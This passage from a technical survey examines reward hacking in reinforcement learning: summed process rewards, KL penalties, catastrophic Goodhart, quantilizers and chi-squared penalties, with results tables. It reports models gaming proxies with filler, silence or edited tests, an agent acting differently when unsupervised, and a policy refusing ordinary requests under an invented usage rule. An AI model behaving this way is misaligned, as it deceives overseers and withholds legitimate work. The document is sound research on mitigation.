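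Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so an extra step cannot raise the total. *Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The intermediate scores cancel when added up, so the total for a solution is the first step's score plus the reward for the answer. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely next token.

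| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer plus step scores with both | 31.44% |

The third result comes from the first pass through the training data, before accuracy fell further. The remedies prevented the collapse, but the best combination beat the plain answer reward by less than 1 point, so the remedies mostly just stopped the step scores from doing harm.

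*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping and concludes that they leave the best policy unchanged. This is true only if training rewards the change in score from one step to the next and the potential returns to 0 at the end. Adding up the scores themselves can change the best policy, as the filler steps show.

Whether the summed reward favors too many steps or too few depends on how each step's score enters the sum. If each step adds its probability of being correct, more steps mean more reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives a version that adds the logarithm of that probability. Because this logarithm is never positive, an extra step cannot raise the total, and a model might learn to write too few.

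### Judging a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that the main problem is summing the step scores. A process reward model can be good at choosing among finished solutions. When they used theirs to pick from 1,024 answers by another model, accuracy on MATH was 62.6 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for a single answer and 57.4 percent for a majority vote. Solutions are commonly judged by their lowest-scoring step when choosing among them, whereas training normally adds the scores up.

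With summed scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed at step 25, and its average over five mathematics tests soon fell to about 30 percent, below the 39.5 percent it had started with. Opening remarks about how to approach a problem scored better than attempts to solve it, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. When the lowest score determined the reward, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version averaged 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for training on verified answers alone, and this method reached the same accuracy in about a third of the steps.

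This delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored such a line highly without any information about whether a solution would follow.

Cheng and colleagues then supplied correct answers for a tenth of the roughly 8,000 training problems. Training stayed stable, and average accuracy rose to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of the gain over verified answers alone came from one test of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. But the combination also did best on the two other models they trained, beating the next-best method by 2.0 and 2.7 points. Changing how they combined the scores used no new information and delayed the hacking, but stopping it required some correct answers.

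Other groups have seen the same two extremes. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training with one process reward model led to answers with no reasoning steps, and training with another led, much later, to single-step answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for resembling human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the program that compared the critiques check for repetition first. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found rising rewards, falling accuracy and repetitive text with two kinds of step scores. A third kind, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, did not show these problems.

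Limiting how often a model can collect a reward also seems to help. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a model 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning. Further lines earned nothing extra, so the model had little reason to pad its answers. An audit of 1,319 test answers found an average of 6.13 lines. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones, and a higher share of their lines contained arithmetic, though the audit can't rule out subtler hacks. A model can still exploit a length reward by repeating itself. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a model that answered questions about charts wrote several identical steps to earn such a reward. The researchers replaced it with partial rewards at increasing lengths, so that the model lengthened its reasoning gradually.

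### When step rewards helped both

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the reasoning got better. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) looked at both in agents that edit video with software tools. The agents received an outcome reward for the finished result and a process reward for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on earlier steps. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after the 30th update while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result.

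The researchers then reduced the weight on habits to zero between the 20th and 30th updates. The agent's average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on results alone, and it reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than with the fixed weight. The gain in score is very small, and more reflection isn't necessarily better reflection. But the schedule uses the step rewards early, when they help the agent find useful behavior, and then relies on the reward for the result alone, which makes sense only if that reward is right.

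## What a KL penalty computes

A KL penalty reduces a policy's reward when the policy behaves differently from a reference policy, so its effect on a faulty reward depends on how the reference policy behaves. Unlike dense rewards, which reward particular steps, the penalty never adds reward.

### The penalized objective

Let x stand for a possible output, such as one of the answers a language model could write to a question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a policy π from the reference policy π_ref is

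D_KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_x π(x) log[π(x)/π_ref(x)].

The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy π_ref is zero when the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the *nat*. If π always gives one answer, the divergence is log(1/p), where p is the probability that π_ref gives that answer. That is 2.3 nats if p is one in ten and 13.8 nats if p is one in a million. The divergence is infinite if π ever does something that π_ref never does.

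Training with the penalty maximizes

J_β(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β D_KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, solve it for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log[π*(x)/π_ref(x)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective gives

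J_β(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole agent trajectories.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, compare two outputs by dividing one probability by the other. Z cancels, leaving

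π*(x₁)/π*(x₂) = [π_ref(x₁)/π_ref(x₂)] · exp([r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β).

The trained policy's odds of producing one response rather than another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in the two responses' proxy rewards. The true reward doesn't appear in the formula.

### The reward as evidence

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of two hypotheses by the strength of the evidence to get the posterior odds. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that we should take the resemblance literally. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The network is then trained towards the closest approximation to π* that it can represent, which statisticians call variational inference.

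On this reading, the penalty has a purpose even when the reward is correct. Without it, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring output, or chooses among several if they tie. A storytelling model, for example, might always tell the same story, which users wouldn't want however good the story was. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured people's preferences exactly.

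The penalty's strength, β, determines how much the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a very weak one treats the reward as close to absolute truth. A 1-point lead in reward counts as evidence of about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the evidence correctly, but it doesn't fix errors in the evidence.

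Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between defining the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. These correspond closely to objective failure and optimization failure. A KL penalty changes the target, but the faulty reward is still part of it. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view so far offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

### Rare hacks and common ones

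Suppose a question has two possible answers, one correct and one a hack that earns 1 point more. The table gives the probability of the hack under π* for two reference policies.

| β | Reference gives the hack 1 time in 10 | Reference gives the hack 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.0003% |
| 0.46 | About half | 0.0009% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.2% |
| 0.07 | Over 99.99% | 62% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% | 99.8% |

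The hack's probability reaches 50 percent when β equals its lead in reward divided by the logarithm of the reference policy's odds against it. This value is 1/log 9 ≈ 0.46 for the common hack and about 0.07 for the rare one. Making the hack 100,000 times rarer therefore lets the developer weaken the penalty by a factor of only about six before the hack reaches that probability.

This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is the hack. If the rare answer were correct and deserved its extra point, the KL penalty would delay it just as much, because the penalty delays behavior according to how rare it is under the reference policy, whether or not the behavior is good.

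He et al. object to the penalty for this reason. They trained image generators on proxies such as whether a program could read the requested text in the picture. Ordinary training produced legible text in noisy images with blurry backgrounds. But they argue that penalizing every image also slows improvements that the reference model would rarely produce. Their method penalizes only about a tenth of the images in each batch, choosing those that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do. Those two models assess image quality, so the choice uses information that the proxy lacks.

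They also replace the reference policy with the current one from time to time, which lets the model keep improving. With an ordinary penalty, these replacements would gradually remove the protection. If training reaches the optimum at β = 1 before each replacement, the probability of the common hack rises from 10 percent to 23, 45 and then 69 percent over three rounds. Each round multiplies the odds by the same factor, so three rounds at β = 1 have the same result as one round at β = 1/3.

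In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue more broadly that controls based on a reference policy can be useful, but suppress potentially valuable improvement and hide the question of what the objective should be. Their method changes the reward signal to limit a policy's worst-case regret over a range of plausible rewards.

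### The Boat Race with a reference policy

In the Boat Race, moves have no random outcomes, so we can apply the odds formula to whole runs. The lap and the two-cell loop both earn 50 points in 100 moves, so the reward factor is 1. If the reference boat sails the lap three times as often as the loop, the trained boat will too, for any β.

The same applies on each arrow tile, where going forward and going back are worth the same. Suppose the reference boat behaves the same way at every corner, and on every arrow tile it goes forward with probability f and back with probability b. The penalized optimum then keeps the ratio of f to b at every penalty strength. As β shrinks, the boat stops wasting moves elsewhere, and its expected true score approaches 100f/(f + b).

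| Reference boat at an arrow tile | True score with a weak penalty |
|---|---|
| Moves at random (forward 25%, back 25%) | 50 |
| Usually races (forward 90%, back 1%) | 99 |
| Usually loops (forward 5%, back 90%) | 5 |

The first row matches the result for a small entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward random behavior. In the second row, the penalty almost completely solves the problem. A penalty toward the original racing network would also have counted against the shift from lap to loop that Huang and colleagues produced.

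The improvement comes from the reference policy. If that policy was learned from racers, the KL penalty adds information about racing that the reward left out, so it is more than a generic fix. An untrained reference policy adds no such information.

A good reference policy may not be enough when the proxy ranks the wrong behavior higher. In Absent Supervisor, suppose the reference agent takes the safe detour 99 times out of 100 when the supervisor is away, and the direct path earns 6 points more on the proxy. If we treat the choice of path as a single decision, the trained agent takes the direct path 3 percent of the time at β = 5, 17 percent at β = 2 and 80 percent at β = 1. It takes the direct path more often than the detour once β falls below about 1.3. A developer could calculate that threshold only by knowing that the direct path's 6-point lead was a mistake. A stronger penalty chosen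 for safety would also hold back real improvements.

### When the error has a heavy tail

The hack in the two-answer example earned 1 extra point, but a proxy can overrate some outputs by much more. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy reward U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Its results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws have heavy ones.

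Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a proxy score above t is t^(−2). Then one output in 10^12 scores above t = 1,000,000. Now take a policy that moves 0.001 of its probability onto those outputs and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/10^(−12)) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats.

The policy's average proxy score rises by at least 1,000, because those outputs all score above a million. Further into the tail, the same gain requires even less KL divergence. At t = 10^9, moving a millionth of the probability also raises the average by at least 1,000, with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 nats.

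In the first case, the policy still behaves like the reference policy 99.9 percent of the time, so its true score need not improve. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy has a heavy tail under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small divergence. If the true reward has a light tail, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The formula for π* also does not apply here, because Z is infinite for every β and the penalized objective has no maximum.

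With a light tail, the same trick requires a very large KL divergence. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), moving 0.001 of the probability above a million would add about 1,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward under π* grows without limit as β approaches zero. In that case, a developer would benefit from weakening the penalty.

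Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the proxy to be right on average. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact for outputs with a true reward below −1 or above 1, and in between it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Nearly all of the very highest proxy scores belong to outputs with mediocre true rewards and large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that selecting ever higher proxy scores drives the average true reward to 0. The limit is actually 1, because outputs with true rewards just below 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score, but with either limit the average true reward stops improving.

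Kwa and colleagues also tested two public reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The medium-sized model's scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normal. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 percent of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search found no sign of a heavy tail, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

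So catastrophic Goodhart probably didn't cause the true score to fall in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors and true quality depend on each other. A reward with an upper limit, such as a verifier's pass or fail, rules out the catastrophic case but can still be hacked, since the hack in the two-answer example needed only 1 extra point. Capping a reward can also make it wrong. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

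### A reference policy learned by imitation

The reference policy for a language model is trained to predict what people would write. A developer who trusts those people may hope that a policy kept close to the reference will act much as they would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but an imitator trained on that person's behavior gives that action a probability of 0.5 percent. Imitation training makes the divergence of the person from the imitator small, here only 0.005 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

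The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could predict the person's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program that fits the data has a slightly longer counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will pursue maximum reward. Data from before the event fit both programs equally well, so if the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program keeps about a millionth of the shorter one's weight.

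An agent can exploit that one-in-a-million probability by waiting for the event and then switching to pursuing reward. The switch incurs a one-time KL penalty of about 14 nats. After that, the imitator also predicts reward-seeking, so continuing adds almost no penalty. More training data doesn't remove the opportunity, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The proof is about an ideal imitator that nobody can build, but that imitator already reasons extremely carefully, so making real imitators more careful wouldn't necessarily help.

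To look for something similar in practice, the researchers trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation. The reward was another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral, the reference model, also wrote the student's side. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it either stopped mattering once the teacher model found a good strategy or kept it from learning at all. The researchers instead gave the teacher model a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

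With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies were scored as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which the reference model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

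A budget of 10 nats is large enough for an agent to always do something that the imitator would do in only one of about 22,000 (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They found that in longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower, and they advise developers to watch the total divergence. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL divergence, though it didn't test whether high-reward strategies are usually simple.

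One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If the set includes the correct model of the person, a policy within the KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

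### Quantilizers

With any KL penalty, a hack becomes worthwhile if its reward is high enough. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative that puts a fixed limit on how much more likely any action can become. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes the idea. Her *quantilizer*, the general form of the quantilizing agent described earlier, starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how often people take them. It ranks the actions by expected proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities.

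A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the base distribution produces a hack once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it at most once in 10,000 times, however high its reward. With a KL penalty, the probability of the same hack reached 99.8 percent at β = 0.05. Best-of-n sampling is limited in a similar way, since it can make an answer at most n times as likely.

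The limit on probabilities also keeps a quantilizer's expected hidden harm to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that no other strategy does better on the proxy while keeping the same guarantee. But with q = 0.1, the bound is ten times the base distribution's expected harm, which is reassuring only if that harm is small. In the two-answer example with a common hack, a quantilizer with this q gives the hack every time.

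Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee holds. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, and overrates human demonstrations by at most k on average. Then

E[true reward] ≥ E[proxy reward] − k/q,

where both averages are over the quantilizer's actions. If k is 0.01, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most 0.1 relative to its proxy score. But if the proxy can underrate actions and has only a limit on how far it overrates them, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee. If the error can be anything at all, only imitation has one.

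Carey tried the method on three tasks with human demonstrations. In one, a simulated hopping robot had to travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better on the true reward. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1 percent left only about four games to learn from.

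Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated decisions. Over ten separate choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans instead of single actions restores the tenfold limit, but the agent then needs a base distribution over whole plans.

### Penalizing where the policy goes

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, keeps the idea of a penalty but changes what it measures. As described earlier, its guarantee uses the *chi-squared divergence* χ² and assumes a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. The training objective that follows from it is

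J_proxy(π) − λ√χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and μ_π and μ_ref record how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

The chi-squared divergence rises much faster than the KL divergence when a policy often does something rare. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives once in a million times has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, but the square root of its χ² divergence is about 1,000. In the two-answer example, the common hack takes over when λ falls below 0.3, and the rare one only when λ falls below 0.001. The threshold is about 300 times lower for the rare hack, compared with about six times lower under the KL penalty. The guarantee doesn't cover this example, because the proxy ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The stronger penalty also penalizes rare correct answers just as heavily.

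In long tasks, it matters whether a penalty measures the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, because small differences in actions can add up. One of the test environments is the insulin simulator that Pan and colleagues used, with the roles of the rewards changed. Here the true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. A penalty on actions stays small because each action is close to the reference policy's, but a penalty on visited situations increases as the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

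This penalty can't be calculated directly in a large environment, so the paper trains a second network to distinguish situations reached by the two policies and uses its output to estimate the divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the policy doesn't affect which question it gets.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty set to the strength that gave the best true reward. The tomato task is a gridworld where a robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a spot that makes all the plants look watered. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

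| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | Same as above |
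| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not tested |

Every penalty prevented the worst damage from the faulty proxy. Changing from KL to chi-squared made little difference when the penalty applied only to actions. Applying it to the situations the policy visited helped much more, especially in the insulin task, where policies trained with action penalties did no better than the reference policy.

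The gain from the best penalty depended on the task. In the insulin task, the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions achieved about 86 percent of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic task, it achieved about 11 percent. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from some decisions. Staying near the reference policy kept the agent from doing much more of that damage, but gave it no information about which restrictions to lift.

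## KL penalties in experiments

The formula for the penalized optimum describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. To see what a KL penalty does in practice, researchers vary its strength β, retrain at each setting and measure the true score.

A comparison of penalized and unpenalized policies has to account for how far each has moved from the reference policy. After the same number of training steps, a penalized policy has usually moved less, so it may score better only because training has changed it less. If it also scores better than an unpenalized policy at the same distance, the penalty has changed which answers the policy learned.

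Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that a KL penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance. The policy stopped moving sooner, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

### A sweep with a language-model judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, then used the predictions as the reward. The judge in the KL experiment had 14 billion parameters and scored answers without reasoning first. It agreed closely with the gold judge on held-out answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect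 agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against this judge with no penalty and with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies ended up with similar reward hacking, with high scores from the training judge and falling scores from the gold judge.

Even the strongest of these penalties may have been too weak. The training algorithm, GRPO, divides differences in reward by the standard deviation within each group of answers. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds formula then multiplies the odds of an answer that scores one standard deviation higher by about e^(1/0.1), or 22,000. A much heavier penalty might have prevented the hacking, but it might also have stopped the policy from learning anything.

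When all the answers in a group get nearly the same score, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns meaningless differences into large ones. He et al. found that leaving out this division reduced reward hacking in image generators, though image quality still fell below that of the starting model.

The gold judge in the language-model study also scored some bad answers highly. When Liu and colleagues trained policies with judges that reason before scoring, the gold scores became very high. But the Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage rule that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused in this way, and the gold judge gave the refusal 9 out of 9. So even if a KL penalty had raised the gold score in these runs, the answers might not have been better.

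### When the penalty keeps hacks in

A KL penalty can do harm if training without it would have made hacks rarer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found such a case in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough to calculate every probability exactly. The model is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplies two numbers from 2 to 9. There are 64 problems, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each one, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer.

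The *hack fraction* is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over the problems. Before reinforcement learning, it was about 0.13, and the model's accuracy was 0.44.

In one setting, the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each of the 64 problems. Training without a KL penalty cut the hack fraction to about 0.025 and raised accuracy to 0.978. This happened because the verifier rejects each of those answers on the other 63 problems, and the model uses the same weights for every problem. Each rejection therefore makes the model slightly less likely to give that answer on any problem, including the one where the verifier accepts it.

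With a KL weight of 0.3, the hack fraction returned to its starting value and accuracy fell to 0.821. The odds formula predicts the return in hack fraction, because it leaves the odds between two equally rewarded answers unchanged. Even if every answer passed the verifier, a hack fraction of 0.13 would limit accuracy to about 0.87. The rest of the loss occurs because the penalized policy still sometimes gives answers that the verifier rejects.

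The outcome was very different when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, so no rejections lowered that answer's probability. With GRPO and eight sampled answers per problem, the hack fraction rose by 0.66, to about 0.8. With plain gradient descent, the fraction reached 1 and accuracy fell to 0. A penalty that kept the hack fraction near 0.13 would be very useful here.

Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without it. Suppose 90 percent of the reference policy's accepted answers are correct. A penalty that holds the share at 90 percent does harm if training alone would raise it to 98 percent, but does a lot of good if training alone would lower it to 50 percent. To know which case applies, a developer has to find out which accepted answers are correct.

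They also derived an approximate rule for whether training makes an accepted wrong answer more or less likely. The rule adds up the probability the model gives that answer across the problems, then calculates the share that falls on problems where the verifier accepts it. The answer tends to become more likely if this share is larger than the model's overall pass rate, and less likely if it is smaller. The exact rule also weights each problem by how strongly its updates affect the others. Because the pass rate rises during training, the same wrong answer can become more common early on and rarer later.

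A developer can calculate both quantities without knowing the correct answers, but the calculation gives only the direction of the push and doesn't identify which accepted answers are wrong. The rule also covers only one of the ways problems affect each other. Its predictions matched the sign of the exact cross-problem effect for 93 percent of the averages over problems, but only 70 percent of individual problems.

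This is a toy model, and the researchers deliberately put the wrong answers into it before reinforcement learning. The beneficial suppression also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates they tried with their main optimizer, even wrong answers that passed on only one problem became more common. They suggest, but have not tested, that the same distinction explains why studies of real language models disagree. A leaky test suite accepts different wrong programs for different tasks, while editing the test file, as the Countdown models did, works on every task.

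### Looking for a weight that works

If the KL coefficient β is too small, the policy still learns the hack, and if it is too large, the policy barely changes. Developers hope that some value in between produces the policy they want. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether such a value exists in four gridworlds.

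For each gridworld, they trained three policies:

- The safe policy learned in a version of the environment where the hack was impossible.
- The hacking policy learned from the faulty reward.
- The good policy learned from the true reward.

They then scored each policy by its proxy return J minus λD, where D is its distance from the safe policy and λ is the weight of the penalty. D compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, the kind of distance that worked best in *Correlated Proxies*.

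For the good policy to beat the safe one, λ must be below

(J_good − J_safe)/D_good.

For it to beat the hacking policy, when the hacking policy is further away, λ must be above

(J_hack − J_good)/(D_hack − D_good).

Suppose the proxy returns are 10 for the safe policy, 30 for the good one and 50 for the hack, and the good policy is at distance 4 from the safe one. If the hack is at distance 12, λ must be between 2.5 and 5 for the good policy to score highest, so a weight of 3 works. If the hack is at distance 6, λ must be above 10 and below 5, which is impossible. If the hack is no farther from the safe policy than the good policy is, no positive weight can make up for its higher proxy return.

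The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which at least one weight ranked the good policy first. The experiments used two ways of making the policies random and two measures of distance.

| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
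| 5% random moves, chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random moves, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No weight worked in 118 of the 160 comparisons. Absent Supervisor was the easiest case, probably because the safe policy had trained with the supervisor always present, so it had already learned the detour and was close to the good policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, a diamond earns 1 point per step, but flipping a switch sets the faulty reward for a rock to 10. Only a heavy penalty could outweigh the reward from this hack, but it would also tend to rank the safe policy above the good one.

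The test favors the penalty in one respect, because it allows a different weight for every run, while a developer would have to choose one weight in advance. But it is also strict, because the penalty passes only if it selects the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues compared policies they had already trained and didn't train any under the penalty. Training with the penalty might have produced a different policy, better than the safe one but worse than the good one. The penalties in *Correlated Proxies* often achieved this kind of partial improvement.

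Their own method screens each new experience before learning from it. It performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds, but it has to start with a set of experiences that contains no hacks. They point out that it might not have helped in CoastRunners, where it could have learned early on that the game's points were worth pursuing.

### Where a penalty raised the true score

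In other experiments, a KL penalty clearly improved the results. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions, using reward models trained on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1-Nano then compared the trained models' answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answer.

| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
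|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Training with a KL penalty beat ordinary training at every model size. For the two smaller models, nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on using some kind of penalty. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty, so measurements close to the true objective probably contributed to these gains.

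The penalty also prevented a collapse in the school mathematics experiment described earlier, where a 1.5B model trained against a weak judge. A 0.5B model gained much less from the penalty, reaching 24.2 percent accuracy with it and 20.7 percent without it. When a program instead of a judge checked the answers, the same penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent. The reward was nearly correct in that case, so the penalty mostly hindered learning.

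Image generators show the same trade-off. He and colleagues trained one on two proxies: whether a program could read the requested text in the picture, and whether the picture contained the right objects in the right arrangement. They scored image quality with HPSv3, a model of people's preferences that was not used in training. In the last row, the penalty applies only to the images with the most suspicious proxy scores, following the selective method from the previous section.

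| Training | Text: proxy | Text: quality | Objects: proxy | Objects: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary KL penalty kept image quality slightly above its starting level while the proxy score still improved a lot. The selective penalty reached the full proxy score in the same number of steps. It also kept the images more varied on both tasks, but it scored lower on quality than the ordinary penalty. He and colleagues report other quality measures, but two come from the same models that choose which images to penalize, so HPSv3 is a fairer test.

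We think the ordinary penalty worked because the reference model already made good-looking pictures. The text proxy measures only the text in a picture, so staying close to the reference model supplied the information about appearance that the proxy left out.

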